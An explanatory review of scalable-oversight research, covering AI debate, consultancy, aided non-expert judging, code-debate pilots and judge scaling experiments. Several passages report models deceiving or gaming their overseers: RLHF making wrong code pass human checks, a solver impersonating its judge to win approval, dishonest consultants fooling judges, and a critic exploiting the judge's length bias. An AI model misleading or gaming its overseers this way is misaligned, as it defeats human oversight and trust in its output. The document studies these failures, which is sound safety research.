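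Suppose two debaters disagree about the seventh step of a proof. The judge has the whole proof but cannot follow that step. Neither debater can settle the dispute by quoting text she hasn't seen, and a quotation checker cannot tell her whether the step is valid. The honest debater has to turn the dispute into something she can check, such as a small numerical case in which the step gives an impossible result. Debate could work this way, as it does in the prime-counting example from 2018. But this requires a debater who can simplify and a judge who can recognise a refutation, and a hidden-passage experiment can succeed with much less of either skill.

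Two of Kenton and colleagues' tasks illustrate the difference using questions from GPQA. In the closed version, the judge has to decide a hard question in physics, chemistry or biology. In the extractive version, the debaters can also quote from an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The judge can then decide by working out which answer the explanation supports, even if she couldn't have written the explanation herself.

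Several results suggest that judges in hidden-passage debates depend heavily on quoted evidence. Khan and colleagues had a GPT-4-Turbo judge decide debates that contained only arguments, only quotations, or both. It was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the dishonest side more. Human judges never saw these versions, but 81% of the 16 surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations.

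Arnesen and colleagues separated the benefit of reading both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. Their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, was right 68% of the time when it read one consultant's speeches. Accuracy rose to 72% when it read a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined its scores, and to 75% when it read both consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's. A full debate, in which each side could reply, reached 77%. So most of the 9-point gain came from having a case for each answer. One-turn debates, which gave no chance to reply, did as well as two-turn debates.

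Debate is supposed to work because refuting a lie is easier than telling one. If a judge does as well without the debaters' replies, the experiment does not test that claim. Or the debaters of 2024 may have been bad at rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their models failed to refute each other or the judge failed to use the refutations.

The type of task also affects whether mistakes are attributed to the judge or the debaters. Khan and colleagues found that, in the debates human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67%, the judge had been inattentive in 25%, and the judge had made an invalid leap of logic in 2%. They concluded that the debaters were the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 mistaken verdicts on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, and traced 11 to logical errors by the judge. The honest debater had often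 pointed out the flaw, but the judge had failed to act on it.

The two analyses differ in more than the task, since one concerned people and the other Gemini Pro 1.5, and 12 transcripts is a small sample. Still, the task very likely had some influence. Debaters can easily lose by failing to find the decisive facts when those are in a hidden text, but when everything is visible, the judge's reasoning is more likely to be the weak point. Finding that the debaters were at fault in a hidden-passage experiment is therefore weak evidence that better debaters will fix debate elsewhere.

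These results strengthen the case for testing capability gaps as well. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that supervisors of very capable systems will have anything as dependable as a quotation checker. Khan and colleagues accept much of this, listing the reliance on verified evidence as a limitation and noting that a model may know things from its training that no tool can easily confirm.

### The case for hiding the text

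Researchers still have good reasons to hide the passage. The answer key is reliable, and the experimenter controls the judge's weakness. In a capability-gap experiment, researchers must find a judge weaker than the debaters by a useful amount, and it is hard to say in what respect. A judge may be too weak to follow the debate, as Gemma 7B perhaps was, or may know enough to ignore it.

Khan and colleagues emphasise this last problem. If the judge can see the whole question, she can answer from her own knowledge and ignore the transcript, and researchers then learn little about the debate. If the story is hidden, she has to rely on what the debaters tell her. Hiding it also lets researchers use the most capable model available as the judge. This matters because results with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 as judges were often confusing, and it was hard to tell whether a change to the debate had helped.

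Long stories also give debaters plenty of sentences that seem to support a wrong answer, so a model trained to be honest can defend that answer without conceding. In mathematics or general knowledge, the debater assigned the wrong answer often has no plausible argument. If it concedes, the debate doesn't test whether the judge can spot deception.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a judge without the text has to decide purely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the result more sensitive to reasoning skill. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which GPT-4-Turbo did best with quotations and no arguments. Choosing quotations takes some reasoning, since a debater has to anticipate what will look decisive to a judge who lacks the context. But a debater can be good at that and still be unable to explain a difficult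 proof.

The defence is most convincing when researchers compare two debate formats or two debaters with everything else fixed. It is also convincing for negative results. If debate fails even though the judge can understand the evidence and the quotations are genuine, her lack of expertise is an unlikely cause, and researchers can concentrate on the debaters and the rules. Successful results are harder to generalise from, because the judge never had to assess reasoning beyond her own. They do support using debate where supervisors mainly lack information, as when someone checking a system's summary of ten thousand documents could understand any one of them but will never read them all.

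### What later work found

The 2024 studies did not settle whether debate can help when no text is hidden. Arnesen and colleagues doubted that missing text was the best stand-in for weaker reasoning. They cited one early positive result from George and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 judge stronger models on knowledge questions. Results with human judges have been more favourable than Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks would suggest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reading AI debates about contested factual claims raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy did worse, and it lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who began with mainstream views.

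*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had laypeople judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no hidden text and no quotation checker. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while those who heard a consultant did not improve. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could have come from people abandoning a wrong belief without learning the right one. By a rough calculation, their final accuracy is also compatible with guessing.

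Carro and colleagues report that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies the judge's ability to verify an answer as the main limit on puzzles the judge can see.

In Carro and colleagues' study, the human participants knew little about the topics, while the AI judges could already answer most of the questions. The people lacked facts as well as expertise, and the debates supplied facts, so the contrast between people and models doesn't necessarily show that people are better at judging arguments. An experiment with lay judges can have an information gap even when no text is hidden from them.

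## Aided non-experts: was it the procedure or what they already knew?

Researchers can also credit a method with a success it did not cause. In 2022, a team led by Anthropic reported that non-experts who chatted with an unreliable language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. The team thought that participants had learned to question the model well. A later reanalysis suggested a simpler explanation for part of the result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which would raise accuracy without anyone checking the model's work.

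### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. In their simplified version, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

The questions had four options each and came from the MMLU exam set and the QuALITY reading test. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes with a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful.

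Five people worked on each question set, MMLU and QuALITY. Each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 alone. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because those two scored 84% (MMLU) and 89% (QuALITY) unaided, well above the model. Someone that good isn't a non-expert in the sense that sandwiching requires, but the researchers acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

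| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| Participant with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four participants alone | 66% | 50% |
| Vote of four participants with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The best prompting method had the model reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that an automatic scorer rated highest. Aided participants still beat it by about 10 points on both sets.

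Bowman and colleagues based their explanation on the transcripts and the participants' notes. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked the model for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story to confirm them.

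If these tactics produced the gain, the experiment is good news for oversight, because people caught errors made by a model that knew more than they did. Bowman and colleagues cautioned that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and that the interface revealed the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor would never have. This feedback seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the aided questions.

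### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In an invented example, a woman answers 100 two-option questions. She feels sure about 40 of them and gets 38 of those right. She guesses on the other 60 and gets 30 right, so she scores 68% without help. A model answers the same questions with 75% accuracy, both on the ones she feels sure about and on the ones she guesses.

She now gives her own answer when she feels sure and otherwise copies the model's. She gets 38 right from the first group and 45 from the second, for a total of 83%. This is 15 points better than she does alone and 8 points better than the model, although she has not examined any arguments.

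Suppose that developers then improve the model while she stays the same.

| Model's accuracy | Her accuracy with the rule | Difference from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83% | +8 points |
| 90% | 92% | +2 points |
| 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 98% | 96.8% | −1.2 points |

Her lead over the model is k(a − m), where k is the share of questions she feels sure about, a is her accuracy on those questions, and m is the model's accuracy. The lead disappears when m reaches a, and if m is higher than a, she does worse than if she had copied all of the model's answers.

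The rule is also useless for oversight, even while it still works. If the model is 75% accurate on the 60 questions she can't answer, it gets 15 of them wrong, and she accepts all 15. As in open consultancy, training the model on her verdicts would reinforce those mistakes.

### What the transcripts show

For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues and checked how participants had behaved. They published a revised version, *Confirmation Bias*, at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026.

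On MMLU, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers, the opposite of what might be expected if persistent questioning had exposed the model's mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). They were also less accurate when they had cleared the conversation at least once, a tactic they recommended. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model and found a wider gap, with 3.6 messages for questions participants got right and 5.8 for those they got wrong.

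The correlation between longer conversations and lower accuracy would be expected if participants answered familiar questions without help and turned to the model when they were stuck. It would also be expected if the questioning worked, because people ask more about hard questions and could still get more of them wrong even if every message helped. A participant who strictly followed the rule would send at most one message, but the average was 4.5 even for correct answers. The tests also treat the 399 answers as independent, although they came from only four people. If the least accurate of the four also sent the most messages, that alone could produce the correlation. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule may explain some of the gain.

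Bowman and colleagues' published accuracies allow a rough check of how much the rule could explain. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a participant who scores 57% alone could know about 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If she copied the model on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57% of those, she would score about 76%, close to the 75% that aided participants scored. The match is partly luck, because questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too, and knowledge is rarely all or nothing. Still, the rule could account for most or all of the MMLU gain, so the accuracies alone are no evidence that participants caught the model's errors by questioning it.

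The effect of voting also gives some evidence of whether participants copied the model. If they did, they would share its mistakes, and voting could not remove them. On MMLU, voting raised accuracy by 9 points when participants worked alone but by only 3 when they had the model. On QuALITY, voting added 1 point without the model and 9 with it, so the aided participants there were probably making different mistakes from one another. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so the contrast is approximate.

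QuALITY also differs in its transcripts, where Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy in either the original data or the repeat. Participants scored 49% alone, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they were finding some answers within the five minutes. Recchia and colleagues therefore go a little too far in arguing that the rule would not have been useful there because nobody could know the answers to questions about an unread story. The same rough calculation for a participant who defers whenever her own search fails gives about 72%, compared with the 77% aided participants scored. It also assumes that she has time for a full search before she asks the model. This makes the QuALITY result better evidence that the conversations themselves helped, perhaps because a participant could confirm a quotation in seconds.

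Better prompting may also have contributed to the gain on both sets. Participants often asked the model to reason step by step, and this request raised its accuracy without any human judgement. Getting a better answer this way is useful, but it doesn't necessarily involve evaluating the answer.

### Questions that participants could not answer

If prior knowledge explains the gain, the gain should be smaller when participants know little about the subject. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that very few people know. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

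Participants first gave a probability for each answer without help, then talked to the model for as long as they liked and gave their final probabilities. The instructions included the tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended and a note that the model was usually, but not always, right. Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each answer before the conversation.

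The preprint is inconsistent about which model this was. In one place it says that GPT-4 was known to get 75% of the questions right, but its method description names GPT-3.5, as does the published version.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than participants with its help (p = 0.007). The formula from the invented example suggests that participants' own knowledge could not help, because they were right only 60% of the time even when they claimed to be doing more than guessing. Replacing the model's answers with their own on those questions would, on average, have made them less accurate.

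In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally answered wrong. Seventy-two of them (38%) gave the correct answer anyway, which is worse than a coin toss. By subtraction, participants were right on about 82% of the questions that the model had answered correctly, so they lost more by rejecting good answers than they gained by rejecting bad ones. Accepting every answer would have scored 75% but caught no errors.

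Only some of the 72 cases involved good judgement. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one earlier. In another 12, the participant had found no useful information, had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, or already knew or looked up the answer. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. So the tactics Bowman and colleagues described do sometimes work. Recchia and colleagues doubt the tactics would work on a model that was consistently wrong or a competent liar, since neither would contradict itself so readily.

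Accuracy was 69% without the two arguments and 73% with them. The preregistered test of whether the arguments improved accuracy found no significant effect (p = 0.43). The published version compares each figure with the model's 75% and reports that only the 69% is significantly lower, but this does not show that the arguments helped.

The preprint also reports that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues had found something similar with AI judges, which rejected more of a model's wrong choices when an opponent argued against it. This would be the most useful kind of gain for oversight, but it came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. The arguments made participants less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general, with no clear sign that participants became better at telling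 its right answers from its wrong ones (p = 0.48). The published version reduces the study to a short preliminary experiment and omits this finding.

The experiment also differed from Bowman and colleagues' in ways unrelated to prior knowledge. Participants answered 4 questions with the model instead of 100, so they had little time to learn its weaknesses. They also got no feedback and used a different model. The missing advantage fits the explanation based on prior knowledge, but inexperience could also have contributed.

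### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and an independent source of evidence. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, each of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks. The subjects were similar: contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave another probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually right. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

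The extra questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74% (p = 0.19). This is weak evidence against guided research in general, because the guidance was poor. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of those questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it. Looking for evidence was supposed to reveal mistakes, but on average it made participants even more confident, including when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research did have some value.

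Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The published version adds participants' own accounts, which make this explanation more convincing. Several had found nothing against the answer and treated that as support for it. One wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

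This reasoning is sound only if a search would probably have turned up a contradiction. On a specialised point of surgery or evidence law, 20 minutes of searching by a layperson often would not. Some participants may therefore have been more mistaken about how much they could learn from their search than biased towards the model's answer. Better instructions might correct that mistake, but a general bias towards the model's answer could remain. The study does not separate the two. The researchers paid the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

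The preprint also describes a group of ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had seen it. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Still, the group's average suggests that online research alone could be about as accurate as GPT-4. Yet people who had both were no more accurate than either one alone.

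The spread of scores suggests that most participants who saw GPT-4's answers accepted them. Among those who saw its answers but not its extra questions, scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 in the group without GPT-4. Scores would cluster like this if most people accepted the same answers, and they clustered just below GPT-4's own score of 75%.

In the published version, Recchia and colleagues say that their null results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. They tested only simple procedures and accept that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or stronger methods such as multi-turn debate. Their broader concern is that a supervisor who knows or can guess what a model has claimed may lean towards believing it before any oversight procedure begins.

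### When combining people and models helps

Pooling what people and models know can still produce a worthwhile gain. According to earlier research summarised in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), such gains require people and models to make different errors, and some way to exploit the difference. The answer-or-defer rule is one such way, as long as people can tell when they know something.

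In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied fact-checking of AI outputs. They combined human and AI ratings based on the AI rater's confidence instead of the person's, and got better results than with either alone. This is a practical way to improve ratings today, but it probably has the same limit as the rule. If the model becomes more accurate than people even where it is unsure, handing those cases to people will no longer help.

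Jain and colleagues also gave human raters an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy further. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had read GPT-4's verdict and reasoning before they began their own search.

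## Non-programmers judging code: a failure traced to the debaters

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to study human judges who could see the material but had far less expertise than the models. They asked people who could not program what a piece of code would output, and gave them either two debating models or a single consultant. Judges got slightly more answers right with the consultant. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots and blamed the models for arguing poorly for false answers and making too many mistakes on hard questions. This diagnosis is plausible, but the pilots were tiny and did not test how well the judges would have done alone.

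### The two pilots

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes the work. Each question consisted of a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs. One output was real, and GPT-4 had made up the other to look plausible. Judges could search the web.

All five judges had previously worked on Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. In each pilot, every judge evaluated two debates and two consultancies, spread over the same four questions. The first pilot used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with GPT-4 Turbo arguing. The second used harder problems from the APPS set, with Claude 3 Opus arguing.

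One question in the first pilot asks whether a function returns 22 or 222 when given the number 8 and the base 3. It returns 222, because it subtracts 3 at each step, taking the number from 8 to 5 to 2, and each of these leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The function looks like the standard routine for writing a number in another base, which divides by 3 at each step and would return 22. A non-programmer could follow this after someone explained a few symbols. Both mistaken debate verdicts in the first pilot came on this question, perhaps because the familiar answer was easy to argue for.

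| Pilot | Method | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Debate | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Consultancy | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| APPS, Claude 3 Opus | Debate | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| APPS, Claude 3 Opus | Consultancy | 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |

The intervals are exact binomial, calculated from the published counts. Judges with a true accuracy of 44% would get at least 8 out of 10 right about 2.5% of the time, and judges with a true accuracy of 97% would get 8 or fewer right about as often. A score of 8 out of 10 is therefore compatible with both guessing and near-perfect judgement.

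Even combined, the pilots don't show whether debate or consultancy works better, and the researchers did not claim that they do. Judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, and a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time if the methods were equally good. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the 40 verdicts as independent when they came from five people and eight questions.

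### Why good results in consultancy were a bad sign

The researchers wanted to simulate an AI system that understands things its supervisors do not and can exploit this. A consultant defending a false answer should then often fool the judge, so they used consultancy partly to check that the experiment was valid. If judges can already see through a lone dishonest consultant, the experiment has not created the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

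Overall accuracy in consultancy is a rough version of this check, because it mixes honest and dishonest consultants. The researchers do not report how many consultants were dishonest, but the number can be worked out from their averages. In the first pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 84% with honest consultants, 80% with dishonest ones and 82% overall, so there were five of each. In the second, the averages were 65.6% with honest consultants, 87.5% with dishonest ones and 70% overall, so eight were honest and only two dishonest. A judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80% in the second pilot, so the actual score of 90% is weak evidence that judges could spot lies.

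Neither of those two dishonest consultants can have fooled a judge, since one wrong verdict would have pulled their average below 75%. The only wrong verdict in a consultancy therefore came when the consultant was honest. Judges caught all seven dishonest consultants across both pilots.

The pilots had only seven cases, but they can be compared with the hidden-passage experiment of 2023, where judges were right 60% of the time against dishonest human consultants and 87% of the time against a dishonest GPT-4. Judges would catch all seven only about 3% of the time at 60% accuracy, compared with about 38% of the time at 87%. The pilot results therefore look much more like the earlier results against GPT-4, a poor liar, than like what we would expect against a capable one.

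This validity check could also hide results unfavorable to debate. If researchers discard every experiment in which consultancy does well, consultancy will rarely beat debate in those they keep. It would be fairer to decide beforehand how often dishonest consultants must succeed for an experiment to count, and to apply that threshold regardless of the debate results.

### How the debaters failed

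The judges' comments support the researchers' diagnosis. In the first pilot, one consultant had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for the text "Hello world". When the judge asked for a justification, the consultant appealed to the code's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. In another session, a debater called its assigned answer implausible. GPT-4 Turbo generally argued vaguely, even when the researchers prompted it to discuss specific values in the code.

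Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions suggested it should mislead anyone, so the researchers removed such language. On easy questions, where it usually knew the answer, it still often refused or argued for the other side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on them.

This left few usable questions. The honest debater has to understand the code, while the dishonest one has to argue convincingly for an output that the code doesn't produce. A model that traces code more reliably would make fewer mistakes on the honest side, but it would also more often identify its assigned answer as false, so better tracing alone would not have fixed the experiment.

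The researchers tried to make the arguments more concrete by giving each model an execution trace, a record of how the values change as the code runs. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered the trace to fit the false answer. The traces helped only a little, and the models still made obvious mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 was less than 5.

In the second pilot, judges were also less confident with honest consultants (65.6%) than with dishonest ones (87.5%). This fits the researchers' view that honest models struggled with the harder questions, although the 87.5% figure comes from only two sessions.

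### What the judges did

Some of the evidence suggests that the judges contributed to the failure. The researchers had given them a search engine because a dishonest model could otherwise invent rules for Python and apply them consistently, leaving the judge no way to tell that they were false. But on average, judges ran only 0.8 to 2.3 searches per session, depending on the pilot and method, and opened fewer than one website. Their searches were often poor. Several judges searched for a variable name, which is an arbitrary label chosen by the programmer, so the results would tell them nothing about Python.

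A reader of the post objected that the researchers had not explained how they selected the judges, who might not resemble the people who would supervise advanced AI systems. The same reader suggested the obvious tactic of asking both models what to search for. The judges' earlier experience in Khan and colleagues' debates may have taught them to rely on the transcript instead of searching, because software verified the quotations in those debates and the judge had no need to look anything up.

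Judges often looked for contradictions instead of searching. One judge believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the question was phrased. The answer was correct, but a dishonest consultant that repeated its evidence as consistently would also have passed this test. The researchers noticed that dishonest models were perhaps slightly less consistent, but honest ones contradicted themselves too. These judges might have done much worse with more capable liars, so the debaters' failures may have hidden a weakness in the judging.

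Alternatively, the judges may have needed little help. One wrote that they had worked out the answer themselves by following the computation step by step. Without a baseline for unaided judges, nobody can tell how many questions a careful non-programmer could solve this way. If there were many, the expertise gap was missing because the questions were too easy, and more persuasive models would not have created one. The researchers reasonably moved to harder questions after the first pilot, but this did not measure what judges could do alone.

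The researchers concluded that the pilots were not a negative result for debate. They were right, because an experiment this small, without capable dishonest debaters, is hardly evidence against debate. Nor does it support debate, and the claim that better debaters would have changed the result needed a separate test.

### Training models to win

The research group was already working on better debaters for hidden-passage tasks. Arnesen and colleagues first had their model, Llama 3 8B, imitate earlier debates between people and between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The model then practised against itself in two-turn debates. For each speech, it wrote two versions, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge scored the resulting debates by its confidence in the speaker's answer. Training then made the version with the higher average score more likely.

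This training rewarded the debaters only for persuading the judge, so it did not use the answer key. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants the same way, but without an opponent. Each of two rounds of practice added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions.

The judge also needed training. Without extra training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained, although they were right only half the time. Using this judge would have made consultancy look worse than necessary. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained the judge on human verdicts from the two earlier hidden-passage studies, which made its confidence match its accuracy more closely.

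On 433 new questions, the debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% before self-play to 67% after. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). The share of consultants who convinced the judge also rose, from 36% to 50%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often the judge believed dishonest consultants. Let h be the share of honest consultants the judge believed and w the share of dishonest ones. Half the consultants are honest and half are dishonest, so overall approval is (h + w)/2 and accuracy is (h + 1 − w)/2. Accuracy in consultancy averaged 68% with no clear trend, which makes h − w about 0.36. Approval of 36% before self-play then implies that the judge believed about 18% of dishonest consultants, and approval of 50% after it implies about 32%.

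Training thus seems to have produced a model that, unlike those in the code pilots, could fool the judge fairly often when it defended a false answer. Debate still had its 9-point lead over consultancy. These results support the view that the pilots' debaters could have been improved, and that debate can remain useful when dishonest arguments get better.

The debaters also seem to have learned more general ways of persuading than the consultants did. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, its ranking of the debaters almost matched the trained judge's (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit quirks of one judge.

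Arnesen and colleagues also split the questions by whether the debating model had chosen the correct answer before self-play. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on the 66% of questions where it had, and in 65.7% on the rest. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill in both groups, so practice helped even where the model had been wrong. But the gap between the groups fits what the researchers saw with APPS, where the honest side often failed because it did not know enough.

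The experiment cannot show what would have happened with code and human judges. Arnesen's judge did not have the story, whereas the non-programmers had the code but could not read it. Helping someone who has never seen a program understand one probably depends more on explaining it clearly than on finding a good quotation.

### Convincing mistakes in code

Another experiment showed that training could make wrong code more convincing, even to programmers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs for APPS problems. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training models on human ratings.) They rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks people tended to make.

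Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the model that wrote them was trained, and 47.9% afterwards. The share of correct programs barely changed. Wrong programs now often passed every test the students wrote, and their tangled structure made errors harder to find by reading.

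Models of that period could produce errors in code that fooled people who knew far more than the pilot judges. But those models only had to write the deceptive code, not answer questions about it. Fooling a non-programmer through a long conversation may require different skills. The pilots' consultants usually gave themselves away when a judge kept asking for an explanation.

### Stronger models since 2024

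Michael, who had worked on the pilots, said in October 2024 that models were not yet very good at debating or judging. He expected debate to need the same scale of investment as training on human ratings. Later models argue much better, although getting them to defend false answers still takes some care.

Carro and colleagues ran an experiment on little-known scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant. Human judges were right 51.3% of the time before consultancy and 48.8% after it, so this experiment lacks the suspiciously high consultancy accuracy of the code pilots. Debate had a 9-point lead, but the percentages imply about 80 people in consultancy and 92 in debate, too few to rule out chance. They also required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned answer, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up agreeing.

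The most direct test of better debaters with a judge who can see everything comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve problems while another copy criticised its solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which was higher than the 72.6% peak without one.

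In this design, the solver chooses its own answer, so the model does not need to be able to defend an assigned false one. The researchers also tested a solver instructed to answer wrongly. It was clumsy at first, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was an easier way to win.

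The results support improving the debaters, but the judge was a model and the task was mathematics. Elasky and Nakasako tested models without debate training on code and reasoning tasks, and found that AI judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. None of these experiments repeats the code pilots with human non-programmers.

Training can also turn a debater problem into a judge problem. In early trials without a word limit, the critic in the mathematics experiment wrote longer and longer objections. The judge favoured long answers, so the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

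## Changing the strength of the AI judge

More skilled judges might have done better in the code pilots, but the researchers could not make the same five people more skilled. They would have had to recruit others, who would also have differed in patience, experience and readiness to trust a model. A person also cannot judge the same debate twice without remembering the first time.

With AI judges, researchers can save a set of debates and have a stronger or weaker model read the same transcripts. They can also keep the same model and limit how much it reasons before it answers. If a stronger judge does much better on the same transcripts, the weaker one probably missed something. But the stronger judge may already have known the answer, so researchers also need to measure how well each judge does without the debate. A weak model also may not make the same mistakes as a person. Carro and colleagues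 found that debate corrected people's judgements but not a weaker model's.

### Separate ratings for judges and debaters

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared four AI judges, too few to show how accuracy changes with the judge's ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models judge one another's three-round debates on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The judge could not see any article that came with a question.

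They treat each debate as a game between the judge and the debating model. The judge wins by picking the correct answer; otherwise the debating model wins. Every model gets two Elo ratings, one for judging and one for debating. The formula that Khan and colleagues used for pairs of debaters then predicts how often the judge will be right. It gives 50% if the judge and the debating model are rated equally, and 64% if the judge is rated 100 points higher.

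Engels and colleagues then plot each rating E against the model's general ability g. Their measure of general ability is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expect a curve with three parts:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play the game at all.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and g₂, where each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game.
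- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods, judging ratings rose with general ability while debating ratings stayed level. The pattern was similar on the QuALITY stories and the PrOntoQA logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither rating changed much. Engels and colleagues find these results promising because they suggest that a specialised judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

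The flat line only weakly supports that hope. Each game pairs one judging model with one debating model, which appears to argue both sides. If so, a more capable debating model makes both the liar and its opponent better, and these improvements may cancel out. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a persuasive liar faces a weaker opponent.

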